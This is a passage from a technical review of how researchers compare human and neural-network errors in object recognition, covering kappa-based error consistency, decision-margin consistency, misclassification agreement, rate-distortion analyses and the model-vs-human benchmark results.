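Kappa from a small test depends partly on chance, because a few pictures can change it a lot. Klein and colleagues measure this uncertainty by bootstrapping. From a test of 200 pictures, a program draws 200 at random, putting each one back before the next draw, so some pictures appear several times and others not at all. It keeps the two observers' results for each picture together and calculates kappa for the new set. It repeats this thousands of times, and the range containing the middle 95% of the kappa values is the 95% confidence interval. For the 200 silhouettes in the example, the interval is roughly 0.04 to 0.29.

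The interval can also be calculated with a formula, but Geirhos and colleagues warn that the one Cohen published with kappa in 1960 turned out to be wrong and that many publications still use it. The corrected formula works well unless errors are very rare. The table shows the width of the 95% interval it gives for two equally accurate observers with a true kappa of 0.5.

| Pictures | Both right on 75% | Both right on 90% | Both right on 95% |
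|---|---|---|---|
| 160 | 0.31 | 0.45 | 0.62 |
| 400 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.39 |
| 1,000 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.25 |

The simulations of Klein and colleagues also give an interval about 0.2 wide at 400 trials. They note that this is roughly the size of the difference between people and machines that Geirhos and colleagues reported in 2021. Halving the width takes four times as many pictures. The intervals are wide at high accuracy because most of the information comes from errors, and an observer who is right on 95% of 160 pictures makes only eight errors. The formula itself becomes unreliable with so few errors.

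Bootstrapping can underestimate kappa at high accuracy too. Suppose an observer makes three errors in 160 trials. About one resample in 20 will contain none of the three, and kappa for that resample is automatically 0. These resamples pull the estimates down, and Klein and colleagues found that bootstrapped values fall below the true value when there are few trials and accuracy is extreme.

Klein and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 trials per observer and an accuracy of around 75%, and no higher than 90%. Kappa is easiest to interpret at 50% accuracy, but they defend the higher target because psychophysics experiments usually keep the task easy enough for participants to stay motivated. At 75%, kappa still depends on each model's accuracy, as in the example of the two models that copy equally often.

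A thousand trials per condition would take each person about 37 minutes without breaks, at the Tübingen protocol's 2.2 seconds per trial. The 2018 experiments showed each person only 160 pictures per severity. Averaging kappa over many conditions reduces the uncertainty of the overall score, so a benchmark can be fairly precise as a whole even though its results for a single condition, such as phase noise at one severity, are not.

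A researcher can also estimate the uncertainty before collecting data, by simulating results with the copying model. To simulate the pair in the example with a true kappa of 0.3, a program makes the person right on 75% of pictures and has the model copy the person's result on 38% of them. On the rest, the model is right 41% of the time, which brings its overall accuracy to 54%. Repeating the simulation with different numbers of pictures shows how many the real experiment needs.

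To test whether kappa differs from 0, Geirhos and colleagues simulate pairs of observers whose errors are unrelated and record the values of kappa that arise by chance. For two such observers with accuracies of 75% and 54%, 95% of the values from 200 pictures would lie between about −0.12 and 0.12. The kappa of 0.17 in the example is outside this range, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Klein and colleagues also vary the accuracies between simulations, because an accuracy measured over a finite number of trials is only an estimate.

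These intervals can overlap for two models even if one model's kappa with people is reliably higher, because both models are compared with the same human answers on the same pictures, so their kappas share much of the same chance variation. A better comparison is to bootstrap the difference between the two kappas, using the same resampled pictures for both models. Resampling pictures also doesn't capture how the results would vary with different people. In a study with only four observers, this variation may be considerable, and an interval based on pictures alone will be too narrow.

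These intervals have consequences for published rankings of models, many of which rest on differences smaller than the uncertainty.

### The same picture twice

Using more pictures makes the estimate of kappa more precise, but it doesn't remove a person's internal noise. A person may recognise a faint outline on one trial and miss it on the next, whereas a standard network always gives the same answer to the same picture.

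*Decision-margin consistency* (Alvarez and Konkle, 2024) measured how often this happens. It repeated an experiment from *Beyond accuracy* with edge pictures, which look like line drawings, and showed each picture again later in the session. The 45 participants worked online and chose from the usual 16 categories. Each saw 80 pictures, shown for 50 ms and followed by a mask. Each picture had the same mask both times, so a different mask couldn't explain a different answer. Average accuracy was 80%.

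Kappa was 0.54 between a person's first and second answers (95% interval 0.50 to 0.57) and 0.31 between two different people. Because a person's agreement with themselves is not much better than moderate, the 0.31 alone does not show that different people see the pictures very differently.

The correlation between first and second results was 0.55. Alvarez and Konkle square this to get 0.31 and conclude that up to 69% of the variance in single answers is noise. That seems too high, because when two measurements are equally noisy, their correlation is already the share of the variance that is stable. The share due to noise is therefore about 45%. Squaring the correlation gives a smaller number, the share of the variance in one noisy measurement that the other can predict.

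The results of two different people correlated at 0.33. Dividing by 0.55, the standard correction for noise, gives about 0.6, an estimate of how well two people would agree if each had answered every picture many times. The same correction predicts a correlation of 0.43 when each person's two answers are averaged, which is what Alvarez and Konkle found. Noise therefore accounts for a good part of the disagreement between people, but 0.6 is still well below 1, so people also differ in which pictures they find hard.

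A participant who sees a picture twice may remember it or their earlier answer. If they repeat that answer from memory, their vision seems more consistent than it is, and the estimate of noise is too low.

A model can agree with a person more often than the person agrees with themselves, so a person's self-agreement is not an upper limit for models. If a person gets a picture right on 80% of occasions, their results on two occasions match 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). A model that is always right on that picture matches the person 80% of the time, because only the person's results vary.

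### Decision-margin consistency

Alvarez and Konkle propose a measure that replaces right and wrong with a graded quantity, the decision margin, which compares the strength of the evidence for the correct answer with that for the strongest wrong answer. A picture with a large margin is easy, while one with a margin near zero could be answered correctly or incorrectly. They reason that two observers who process pictures similarly should agree on which ones are easy and which are hard, even if noise changes some of their answers.

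For a network, the margin can be calculated directly from the score that it computes for each category before it converts the scores into probabilities:

margin = (score of the correct category − highest score of any wrong category) / √2

If a picture of a truck gets a score of 6 for "truck", and the highest-scoring wrong category is "car" with 4, the margin is (6 − 4)/√2, or 1.41. If the scores were swapped, the network would answer "car" and the margin would be −1.41. Dividing by √2 turns the difference into a distance from the line where the two scores are equal, on a graph with the scores as its axes. This division doesn't affect the final measure.

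Nobody can read such scores from a person's brain, so Alvarez and Konkle use the share of answers to a picture that are correct. If a picture shows a truck and the evidence for "truck" is far ahead of the evidence for "car", noise will rarely reverse the decision and almost every answer will be right. Noise reverses the decision more often as this margin shrinks, so the share of correct answers rises with the margin, provided that people don't strongly favour certain answers and that the amount of noise doesn't depend on the picture. Alvarez and Konkle acknowledge that these assumptions are simplifications. People might, for instance, pay more attention on difficult trials.

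Decision-margin consistency is the Pearson correlation between two observers' margins across all pictures. It depends on the relative difficulty of the pictures, not on each observer's overall accuracy, so a model that is less accurate than people can still score highly if the same pictures are hard for both.

Estimating how difficult a picture is for one person takes many trials. If someone's true accuracy on a picture is 75%, an experimenter would have to show it to them about 300 times to be reasonably sure of estimating that accuracy to within 5 percentage points. With ten showings, the estimate could easily be anywhere from 50 to 100%. Alvarez and Konkle therefore average over people. In their simulations, 20 to 40 participants were enough for the estimated difficulties to correlate above 0.90 with the true ones. In the experiment with 45 participants, the average accuracies on the first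 and second showings correlated at 0.94.

To calculate human-human agreement, they split the participants into two equal groups, work out each group's accuracy on every picture and correlate the two lists. They repeat this for every possible split and average the results. Each group has only half the people, so its averages are noisier than those of the full sample. A standard correction, the Spearman–Brown formula, estimates what the correlation would be with everyone included:

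r(full) = 2r / (1 + r)

A correlation of 0.70 between the halves becomes 0.82, for example.

Alvarez and Konkle applied error consistency and their own measure, based on decision margins, to the data for silhouettes, edge pictures and cue-conflict pictures, which combine the shape of one object with the surface texture of another. The models were a range of ImageNet-trained networks. Agreement between people was much higher with decision margins than with error consistency. Agreement between models also rose, even though models have no noise to remove, because a graded margin contains more information than a right or wrong answer. Models agreed with each other more than people did when measured by error consistency, but less than people did when measured by decision margins.

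Human-model agreement rose only slightly, and the gap between it and human-human agreement was, if anything, larger than before. Alvarez and Konkle conclude that human and machine decisions differ more than error consistency had suggested.

Some of this change comes from how the measure works. Noise in people's answers lowers the correlation between two people more than the correlation between a person and a network, because both people add noise in the first case and only one does in the second. If 55% of the variance in single answers is stable, removing the noise multiplies a correlation between two people by about 1.8 and a correlation between a person and a network by only about 1.3. Human-human agreement would therefore rise more even if the networks resembled people quite closely.

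The new human-human figure also measures agreement between group averages. Averaging over five people removes their personal differences along with their noise, so two groups can agree almost perfectly even when their members do not. The networks were compared individually. A fairer test of whether people agree with each other more than networks do would compare the averages of two groups of networks.

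The human-model comparison has a further disadvantage because it mixes two scales. Human accuracy can't rise above 100%, but a network's margin can keep growing, so the relation between them curves at the top. This lowers the Pearson correlation, though probably only slightly. In a simple simulation of people who average 80%, a model whose margins matched the human evidence exactly would still correlate at about 0.91 with human accuracy. A rank correlation would avoid the problem because it uses only the order of the pictures.

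None of these objections accounts for the models' low agreement with people. If human noise were the main cause, averaging it out should have raised agreement substantially, and it did not. The claim that the gap has widened is less certain, because the two measures use different scales and the human side of the comparison changed from individuals to groups.

The choice between the measures depends on what a researcher wants to predict. Error consistency suits predictions of one person's successes and failures, including noise, and can be calculated from a single answer per picture. Decision-margin consistency suits predictions of how difficult pictures are for people on average, but it requires many people per picture and access to a model's internal scores, which the makers of commercial chat models often withhold. For either purpose, Alvarez and Konkle advise collecting at least two answers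 to each picture, since a single answer can't show how much of the disagreement is noise. In a session of fixed length, collecting two answers halves the number of different pictures, which makes the 1,000 trials recommended by Klein and colleagues even harder to reach.

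## How are the wrong answers themselves compared?

If a person mistakes a blurred cat for a dog, a model that answers "dog" and one that answers "bottle" have the same error consistency with that person, even though most people would find "dog" a more understandable mistake.

Xu, Bikakis and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Error Alignment for Decision-Making Systems*, compare the problem to a multiple-choice exam. Two students who miss the same question may both have guessed, but if they keep choosing the same wrong options, they probably share a misunderstanding. The question may also be ambiguous, in which case the shared mistake is weaker evidence of a shared misunderstanding. Similarly, if blur has removed everything that distinguishes a cat from a dog, two observers may both answer "dog" even if they process the picture very differently.

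### Misclassification agreement

Misclassification agreement (MA), which Xu and colleagues introduced, uses only the pictures that both observers got wrong. It applies Cohen's kappa to the labels they gave. Let o be the share of these pictures to which both gave the same label. If one observer gave label k to a share a_k of them and the other to a share b_k, the agreement expected by chance among C labels is

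e = a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + a_C·b_C

MA = (o − e) / (1 − e)

Suppose a person and a model both miss 40 pictures and give the same wrong label to 14 of them, so o is 0.35. The person called 12 of the 40 "dog", 8 "car" and 4 "bird", while the model called 16 "dog", 4 "car" and 4 "bird". They used no other labels in common. Chance agreement is 0.30 × 0.40 + 0.20 × 0.10 + 0.10 × 0.10, or 0.15. MA is therefore (0.35 − 0.15) / (1 − 0.15), or about 0.24.

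An estimate from 40 shared errors is rough, with a 95% interval of about 0.06 to 0.41, and many tests provide fewer. Two observers who are each right on 75% of 160 pictures, with an error consistency of 0.5, share about 25 errors. At 95% accuracy and the same error consistency, they share about four, so few that MA is almost meaningless.

The chance correction also removes any agreement that comes from a shared favourite answer. Under strong noise, ResNet-152 called almost everything a bottle. If a person says "bottle" for half of the pictures that both miss, and the network says it for all of them, they match on half of those pictures. Chance predicts the same rate, so MA is 0. This is sensible if "bottle" is only a habit, but the score does not show that both observers fell back on the same label.

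MA can be above 0 even if two observers' labels for individual pictures are unrelated. Suppose both observers mislabel cats as dogs or bears at random, and trucks as cars or boats at random, and that half of their shared errors are on cats and half on trucks. Their wrong labels match half the time. Each of the four labels makes up a quarter of each observer's answers, so chance agreement is only 0.25 and MA is 0.33. The agreement above chance comes only from the observers' shared tendency to confuse certain categories. A researcher could remove this effect by calculating MA separately for each true category, but each calculation would use even fewer shared errors.

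Human guessing affects MA strongly. Suppose two people would give the same wrong label to every picture they both miss, except that each of them guesses half the time. Both give the label they perceived on only a quarter of these pictures, which limits MA to about 0.25. A network that never guesses could reach about 0.5 with either person. Xu and colleagues suggest that guessing on very unclear pictures may have influenced their results with model-vs-human. On one set of pictures with altered textures, MA between people was well below MA between most pairs of models, although error consistency did not show this difference.

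Across all the picture sets tested, some pairs of observers had high error consistency and low MA, mostly on heavily altered pictures that both often got wrong. Other pairs had moderate or high MA and very low error consistency, mostly where accuracy was high and shared errors were probably rare. The two measures therefore provide different information, but either can mislead when a test has too few pictures of the kind that measure needs.

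There is some evidence that a model's wrong labels reflect how it works. Xu and colleagues compared networks on ImageNet-A, a collection of natural photographs that are difficult for networks, and also measured how similar their internal activations were. Inception, a CNN, differed internally from the other CNNs. MA also distinguished it from them, and error consistency did so less clearly. But both measures largely missed the internal difference between CNNs and large transformers. Nobody has made the same check with people, since it requires access to their internal activity.

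### Class-level error divergence

Unlike MA, class-level error divergence (CLED) doesn't require both observers to have seen the same pictures. It compares only how often each observer gives each wrong label to each category. It starts from the confusion matrix and sets the entries for correct answers to zero. Otherwise, two accurate observers would look alike mainly because they were both usually right.

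Suppose a person and a model each mislabel 20 cats, as follows.

| Observer | "dog" | "bear" | "bottle" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 15 | 5 | 0 |
| Model | 5 | 0 | 15 |

Xu and colleagues add 0.5 to every label's count before converting the counts into proportions, to avoid reading too much into small counts. This smoothing prior amounts to assuming at the start that any label is possible. With 16 labels, it adds 8 to each total, so the person's proportion is 15.5/28, or 0.55, for "dog" and 0.5/28, or 0.02, for "bottle".

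The next step measures how far apart the two sets of proportions, P and Q, are. It uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD), which compares each set with their average, M:

JSD = ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M)

JSD is 0 if the proportions are identical and 1 bit if the observers have no label in common. For the cats it is 0.36 bits, compared with 0.59 without smoothing. If each observer had made only one error, "dog" for the person and "bottle" for the model, smoothing would have reduced JSD from 1 to 0.04. Smoothing prevents a single mistake from counting as total disagreement, but it can also make observers with few errors look more alike than they are. With ten times as many errors in the same proportions as in the table, JSD would be 0.55.

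CLED adds up the divergences of all categories, each multiplied by the number of errors the two observers made on that category:

CLED = Σ (errors by A + errors by B) × JSD

The cats contribute 40 × 0.36, or about 14. Categories with many errors count most, which is reasonable because their proportions are the most reliable. But because the formula uses raw counts, a test with twice as many pictures gives at least twice the divergence. A model that makes more errors also tends to get a higher CLED for the same mismatch in labels. Dividing by the total number of errors would give an average divergence, which researchers could compare more safely between tests and models.

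Unlike MA, CLED can compare errors made on different pictures, so a researcher can compare a new model with an old one even if only the old model's confusion matrix survives. Xu and colleagues (2026) used CLED to compare people's errors on blurred pictures with other people's errors on faint ones.

Like any comparison of confusion matrices, CLED can't detect whether two observers mislabel the same pictures. It also needs many errors, since 16 categories with 15 possible wrong labels each make 240 kinds of mistake, and a person who is right on 75% of 160 pictures makes only 40 mistakes.

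Neither MA nor CLED accounts for how similar two labels are. If a person calls a cat a dog, a model gets no more credit for "bear" than for "bottle". A weighted version of kappa could give partial credit for similar labels, but someone would have to decide how similar each pair of labels is.

### People, monkeys and networks

Researchers can also control which wrong answer is available. In *Large-Scale, High-Resolution Comparison of the Core Visual Object Recognition Behavior…* (2018), Rajalingham, Issa and colleagues showed an image for 100 ms and then offered two objects to choose from, such as an elephant and a bear. With 24 objects there are 276 pairs, so the experiment measured every possible confusion, including those observers would rarely make if they could choose freely. But it couldn't show which wrong label an observer would have chosen from a longer list.

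The researchers placed computer models of the objects in random positions and rotations on unrelated photographic backgrounds. They collected 927,296 answers from 1,472 people online and 836,117 from five macaques, which answered by touching a tablet in their home cages and received juice for correct answers. The networks were CNNs from AlexNet to Inception-v3, each with a new final layer trained on the 24 objects.

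For each comparison, Rajalingham and colleagues calculated a sensitivity index:

d′ = Z(hit rate) − Z(false alarm rate)

When the choice is between elephant and bear, the hit rate is the share of elephants the observer calls elephants, and the false alarm rate is the share of bears the observer calls elephants. Z converts each rate into standard deviations of a bell curve. An observer with a hit rate of 84% and a false alarm rate of 16% has a d′ of about 2. Someone who says "elephant" to everything has a high hit rate but an equally high false alarm rate, so this strategy does not raise their d′.

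The researchers calculated d′ for whole objects and for 240 single images, both against all other objects together and against each other object separately. From each single-image value, they subtracted the average for the object shown. The remaining pattern shows, for example, whether one image of an elephant is harder to recognize than other images of elephants. They then correlated each observer's pattern with that of the 1,472 people and corrected for noise, so that a perfect copy of the human pattern would be expected to score 1.

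| Pattern | Five other people | Five macaques | Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each object against all others | 0.97 | 0.90 | close to macaques or better |
| Each object against each other one | 0.94 | 0.77 | above 0.80 |
| Each image against all other objects | 0.96 | 0.77 | 0.62 (Inception-v3) |
| Each image against each other object | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.53 (Inception-v3) |

The networks resembled people about as closely as macaques did in which objects they confused, but clearly less closely in which images caused the confusion. A test based only on confusion matrices would not have shown this difference. Inception-v3 was the most human-like network.

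Noise does not explain the difference either. Rajalingham and colleagues removed the part of each network's image-level pattern that the human pattern predicted. Networks with different designs still shared about 70% of the explainable variance in what was left, so they differed from people in similar ways. The image-level pattern also seems fairly stable among primates. *Marmoset core visual object recognition behavior is comparable to that of macaques* reports correlations with the human pattern of 0.73 for marmosets and 0.77 for macaques.

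The human pattern is an average over many people, each of whom contributed only about 150 trials, so a network could differ from it and still resemble some individual. Rajalingham and colleagues averaged several copies of Inception-v3, trained from different starting points, but even a large group of copies would have matched the human pattern on single images less closely than the monkeys did.

### Errors as a noisy channel

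Two papers from 2026 summarise an observer's confusion matrix as a curve. They use rate-distortion theory, which Claude Shannon developed to study lossy compression. Saving a photograph as a smaller file usually damages it more, and the theory gives the minimum information that must be kept to hold the damage below a chosen level. Here, "distortion" means the average severity of the errors, not an alteration to the image such as blur.

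Caglar, Mediano and Lin (2026), in *Same Compression Principle, Different Geometry*, treat an observer as a noisy channel that takes in a category and puts out an answer. The rate is the information that the answer carries about the category. With 16 equally common categories, the rate is 4 bits if every answer is right and 0 if the observer guesses at random. Between these extremes, it depends on the pattern of errors as well as their number. At 75% accuracy, it is 2.2 bits if the errors spread evenly over all wrong labels, but 3.2 bits if each category has its own single wrong label.

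The method next needs a cost for each kind of error, which it infers from the confusion matrix. It assumes that an observer avoids costly errors, so that the probability of answering y to category x is

p(y | x) ∝ p(y) × exp(−λ × cost of answering y to x)

where p(y) is how often the observer gives that answer overall, and λ is how strongly they avoid costs. A program looks for costs that reproduce the observed confusions while staying close to its starting assumptions. If a person often calls cats dogs but hardly ever calls them bottles, "dog" gets a low cost and "bottle" a high one. These costs redescribe the confusions and don't measure what anyone would mind getting wrong.

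The program then varies λ. When λ is near zero, costs don't matter and the answers carry almost no information. As λ rises, the answers carry more information and the average cost falls. Plotting information against cost gives the rate-distortion curve. Caglar and colleagues summarise this curve by its typical slope, its curvature (how much the slope varies) and the area under it. They interpret low curvature as a gradual loss of performance and high curvature as a sudden one.

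They applied this to the Tübingen experiments and model-vs-human, with 18 networks and 12 kinds of alteration. Most network families had steeper and more strongly curved functions than people. Several families had 1.3 to 2.2 times the human curvature, and networks that use only small patches of the picture had about 29 times. Vision transformers' curvature was not detectably different from people's. CLIP's accuracy was close to people's, but its slope and curvature were both higher, so the curves add information beyond accuracy.

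The curves are hard to interpret as evidence of sudden failure, because each comes from a single confusion matrix. The observer's behaviour determines only one point on the curve, and the rest comes from the assumed formula. Caglar and colleagues compared curvature with how abruptly accuracy actually fell as pictures got worse. Networks with higher curvature lost accuracy more suddenly under alterations such as noise and blur, but more gradually under reduced contrast and phase noise. So calling networks with high curvature "brittle" is justified only for some alterations.

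The size of the curvature also depends on the range of λ. When the same researchers tried other ranges in their companion paper, curvature changed by up to four orders of magnitude, although its ranking of observers and conditions stayed similar. The area hardly changed, so it is the safer summary.

### Which way a confusion runs

An observer may mistake cats for dogs more often than dogs for cats. Rajalingham and colleagues' index for pairs of objects can't show this difference because it combines both directions in one number. Human judgements of similarity are often asymmetric too. For example, people judge an ellipse to be more like a circle than a circle is like an ellipse.

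In *Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry*, Caglar, Mediano and Lin (2026) measured this asymmetry in two ways across the 120 possible pairs of 16 categories. Breadth is the share of pairs in which the error rates in the two directions differ. Strength is the average size of the difference in those pairs. If someone labels 20% of cats as dogs and 5% of dogs as cats, the difference is 15 percentage points.

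| Observers | Breadth | Strength (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| People | 71% | 4.2 |
| All networks | 54% | 14.1 |
| Networks trained on one alteration | 50% | 3.0 |
| Networks trained on many kinds of noise | 58% | 2.5 |

People had small asymmetries in many pairs, while networks had large ones in fewer pairs. A network might mistake many kinds of object for bottles but rarely mistake a bottle for anything else. The favoured labels usually changed from one alteration to another, so the networks were not simply giving the same answer every time. Networks trained on altered pictures had about the same overall asymmetry as people, but their asymmetries were weak and limited to fewer pairs.

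The difference in strength is the more convincing result. Every individual person had weaker asymmetries than the standard CNNs, so pooling people's answers doesn't explain the difference. Breadth is more doubtful because it counts even the smallest difference. If an observer calls 10 of 40 cats dogs and 9 of 40 dogs cats, the pair counts as asymmetric, although luck could easily explain the difference. Occasional guesses and slips would also make people's asymmetries look broad and weak, because they scatter errors over many pairs. Breadth also depends on the amount of data. Caglar and colleagues found lower breadth for individual people than for pooled ones and attribute this to the smaller number of trials.

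It is less clear whether asymmetry explains the shape of the curves. In simulations that held accuracy constant, weak asymmetries in many pairs increased the area under the curve, and strong ones directed at a few labels reduced it. In the real data, most of the link between overall asymmetry and the curves disappeared once the researchers controlled for accuracy. *Same Compression Principle* cites the companion paper as evidence of a link that accuracy doesn't explain, but that paper's analysis of people and networks gives the claim little support.

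Many researchers average both directions of each confusion before analysing a confusion matrix, so that "cat called dog" and "dog called cat" get the same value. This step multiplied the curvature by about 1.7 for people and 3.9 for ResNet-152, so it can distort a comparison between them.

Breadth, strength and the rate-distortion curve don't depend on which categories an observer confuses. A model that confused cats with bottles as often as people confuse cats with dogs could have the same curve as a person, if the rest of its confusions were rearranged to match. Detecting the difference requires a measure that compares the labels themselves, such as MA or CLED.

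## Do models that match human accuracy make human errors?

In most experiments so far, models that match human accuracy have not made the same errors as people. Between 2018 and 2025, the best networks went from well behind people on distorted pictures to level with them or ahead, but the pictures they got wrong still differed from the ones people got wrong. The main experiments all come from overlapping groups of researchers in Tübingen and use similar test protocols. This makes the results fairly easy to compare, but a weakness in the shared parts of the protocols would affect all of them.

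### Three networks fall behind

In 2018, Geirhos and colleagues compared people with three well-known CNNs, GoogLeNet, VGG-19 and ResNet-152, all trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs. The networks were less accurate than people, by an amount that depended on the distortion, so they could not yet be used to test whether models that match human accuracy make human errors.

| Distortion | More accurate |
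|---|---|
| Greyscale, opponent colours | about equal |
| Low contrast, phase noise, equalised power spectrum | people, by a small margin |
| Uniform noise, blur, high-pass filtering, rotation, Eidolon I, II and III | people, by a larger margin |

"Opponent colours" means replacing each colour with its opposite. Equalising the power spectrum gives every picture the same balance of coarse and fine detail.

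The researchers used entropy to measure how evenly each observer spread their answers over the 16 categories, because each person had seen different pictures and they couldn't compare errors picture by picture. Entropy ranged from 0 bits, if an observer always gave the same answer, to 4 bits, if they gave all 16 equally often. People's answers stayed fairly even as the pictures became more distorted. All three networks chose a few categories more and more often, and which categories these were depended on the type of distortion.

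Answers spread evenly across categories are not necessarily accurate. A person who recognises nothing and clicks at random also has an entropy near 4 bits, whereas a network with hardly any evidence still returns whichever category scores highest. Flattening a network's probabilities and drawing its answer at random from them would make its answers more even, but Geirhos and colleagues found that this lowered accuracy dramatically. The bias toward certain categories is therefore not just a side effect of always choosing the top one.

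### Learning one kind of noise

The researchers then trained new ResNet-50 networks from scratch on distorted pictures. Each network had 16 outputs instead of 1,000 and learned only from the ImageNet pictures in the 16 categories, about a fifth of the dataset. Networks trained on a single distortion beat people on that distortion by a wide margin. The distorted pictures therefore still contained enough information to identify the objects, and an ordinary CNN could learn to use it.

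This skill did not carry over to other distortions. Salt-and-pepper noise turns random pixels black or white, while uniform noise makes every pixel randomly lighter or darker. The two look similar to people, but a network trained on either one was close to the chance level of 6% on the other. The laboratory data for people cover only uniform noise. Geirhos and colleagues expect people to do about as well with salt-and-pepper noise, but they base this on informal comparisons.

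Training on more varied images did not solve the problem. Two networks were each trained on eight kinds of image, with one of the two types of noise left out. Both became accurate on all eight kinds but reached only 11 to 14% accuracy on the omitted noise, compared with over 70% for a network trained on it. Other networks were trained on uniform noise and one other distortion. They did somewhat better than the networks trained on a single distortion, even on a few distortions they had not been trained on. But they were also trained for twice as long, and a network trained that long on uniform noise alone improved too.

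Geirhos and colleagues contrast this with a person at a carnival, who can recognise objects through a shower of confetti without having seen one before. The contrast is fair, although anyone who has watched a badly tuned television has seen something like uniform noise. The test with one distortion left out also covers only two cases, both of them noise, and uniform noise was among the hardest distortions for every network. Testing two kinds of blur instead might have given a better result.

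The networks trained on a single distortion show that a model can exceed human accuracy on noisy pictures yet cope worse than people with unfamiliar noise. A high score on one distortion is therefore poor evidence that a model recognises objects as people do.

### Networks that fail together

Two years later, Geirhos and colleagues compared errors picture by picture. Ten people and 16 ImageNet-trained CNNs had judged the same 1,280 cue-conflict pictures, 160 edge pictures and 160 silhouettes. The researchers also tested CORnet-S, a recurrent network, in which some layers feed their output back into themselves. CORnet-S had scored highest on Brain-Score, a public benchmark that ranks networks by how well they predict primates' brain activity and behaviour. Its makers called it the best current model of the part of the primate brain that recognises objects.

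The table shows error consistency (kappa) on the cue-conflict pictures.

| Observers | Error consistency |
|---|---|
| Two people | 0.331 |
| A person and AlexNet | 0.080 |
| A person and ResNet-50 | 0.068 |
| A person and CORnet-S | 0.066 |
| ResNet-50 and CORnet-S | 0.711 |

If two observers' errors are unrelated, their kappa on 1,280 pictures will fall within about 0.055 of zero 95% of the time. The typical agreement between a person and a network is only just outside that range. CORnet-S's errors are no more human-like than those of ResNet-50, which has no feedback, and the two networks fail on largely the same pictures. Every person agreed with CORnet-S less than any two people agreed with each other. These results show that a network can lead Brain-Score and still misclassify quite different pictures from people, but testing one recurrent network can't show that feedback is irrelevant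 to human errors.

Part of the gap comes from the networks' lower accuracy. The shape counts as the correct answer in a cue-conflict picture, but networks often go by the texture, so they score below people. In the simplified model where two observers' evidence correlates at 0.5, lowering one observer's accuracy from 75% to 30% reduces kappa from 0.31 to 0.17, which is still well above 0.07.

On the edge pictures, too, agreement between people and networks was close to zero, while on silhouettes it was higher. In all three experiments the CNNs agreed with each other more than people did. The highest agreement, 0.793, was between DenseNet-121 and ResNet-18, which differ in design and have 121 and 18 layers. This matters when several networks are combined by vote, because the vote corrects few errors if they all miss the same pictures. It is less certain that networks are more alike than people,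 since Alvarez and Konkle found people more alike when they compared decision margins.

Geirhos and colleagues also asked whether networks that do better on ImageNet make more human-like errors. For cue-conflict and edge pictures, ImageNet accuracy explained less than 1% of the variation in agreement with people. AlexNet, from 2012, agreed with people about as well as much newer networks. For silhouettes, more accurate networks agreed more with people, and accuracy explained about a quarter of the variation. The statistical test for the silhouette result treats the 160 pairings of 16 networks with ten people as independent. But each network and each person appears in many pairings, so the tiny published p-value overstates the evidence.

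On ordinary ImageNet photographs, by contrast, better networks agreed less with people. This is weak evidence of a real divergence. Only two people took part, and people and networks were both right on about 96% of the pictures, which leaves few errors to compare.

### Fifty-two models and 17 sets of pictures

By 2021 some models had caught up with people in accuracy, so researchers could test directly whether equally accurate models make errors similar to people's. For the model-vs-human benchmark, Geirhos and colleagues collected 85,120 trials from 90 people on 17 sets of altered pictures. Twelve of the sets reuse distortions from 2018, but this time several people judged the same pictures. The other five contain sketches, edge pictures, silhouettes, cue-conflict pictures, and pictures stylized to have the texture of a painting.

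The 52 models differed in design, in how they learned and in how much they learned from.

| Models | Number | How they differ |
|---|---|---|
| Standard CNNs | 24 | trained on about 1 million labelled ImageNet pictures |
| Self-supervised CNNs | 8 | learned mostly without labels |
| Big Transfer | 6 | CNNs trained on 14 million pictures |
| Adversarially trained CNNs | 5 | trained to resist small changes designed to fool them |
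| Vision transformers | 5 | trained on 1 or 14 million pictures |
| SWSL | 2 | CNNs trained on 940 million pictures |
| Noisy Student | 1 | CNN trained on 300 million pictures, with labels supplied by a network |
| CLIP | 1 | vision transformer trained on 400 million pictures with text |

Noisy Student and the largest vision transformer trained on 14 million images were more accurate than people on average across all 17 datasets. CLIP was slightly less accurate than people. All three models had trained on far more than ImageNet's usual million images, and the size of the training set had the largest effect on accuracy. Standard CNNs with a large training set were more accurate than a small vision transformer trained only on ImageNet.

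Other changes made less difference. Most self-supervised CNNs did about as well as standard ones. Three versions of SimCLR coped better with noise, low contrast and high-pass filtering, but ordinary supervised networks did equally well when trained on images altered in the same ways. Adversarial training made networks worse at handling random distortions, and stronger adversarial training made them worse still. Rotating the images by 90 degrees cut accuracy by 50%.

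The errors changed much less than the accuracy did. Average error consistency was higher between people than between people and any model, including the two models that were more accurate than people. Among the models, CLIP had the highest error consistency with people.

Noisy Student is the clearest case of a model that is more accurate than people but makes different errors from them. It ranked first among the models on both accuracy and observed consistency, which is agreement with people before correcting for chance. But on error consistency, which does correct for chance, it ranked eighth from the bottom, close to AlexNet. Its observed consistency was high mostly because it and people were both right so often.

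The benchmark's overall ranking averages a model's ranks on three measures. One of these, accuracy difference, is the average squared gap between a person's and a model's accuracy in each condition. A second measure also depends heavily on accuracy, so a model can rise in the overall ranking without making more human-like errors.

### Where greater accuracy went with more human errors

The average over 17 sets combines two different patterns. On five sets (sketches, silhouettes, edge pictures, cue-conflict pictures and blur), people were generally more accurate than the models. On these sets, more accurate models made errors more like people's, and the relation was nearly perfect. Models trained on large datasets were the most accurate and made the most human-like errors. On the other twelve sets, where the best models exceeded human accuracy, more accurate models showed no greater error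 consistency with people.

Some of this pattern could arise without any model becoming more human-like. In the simplified model, with evidence correlated at 0.5 and a person who is right on 75% of pictures, kappa rises from 0.17 to 0.31 as the machine's accuracy increases from 30% to 75%, then falls to 0.23 at 90%. The underlying similarity stays the same throughout, so kappa changes only because the machine's accuracy approaches and then passes the person's.

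Accuracy can't fully explain agreement, because CLIP came closest to human accuracy of all 52 models and still agreed with people less than they agreed with each other. But the nearly perfect relation makes the rise on the five sets look more impressive than it is. A fairer test would compare models with equal accuracy but different training set sizes.

The most encouraging result came from the sketches, where CLIP and the SWSL models agreed with people more than with standard networks, which no earlier model had done. Part of the improvement may come from the drawings in their training sets rather than a more human way of recognising objects in general. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to separate familiar from unfamiliar pictures for such models. They think CLIP's training data probably included greyscale and low-contrast pictures, but probably not eidolons or cue-conflict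 ones.

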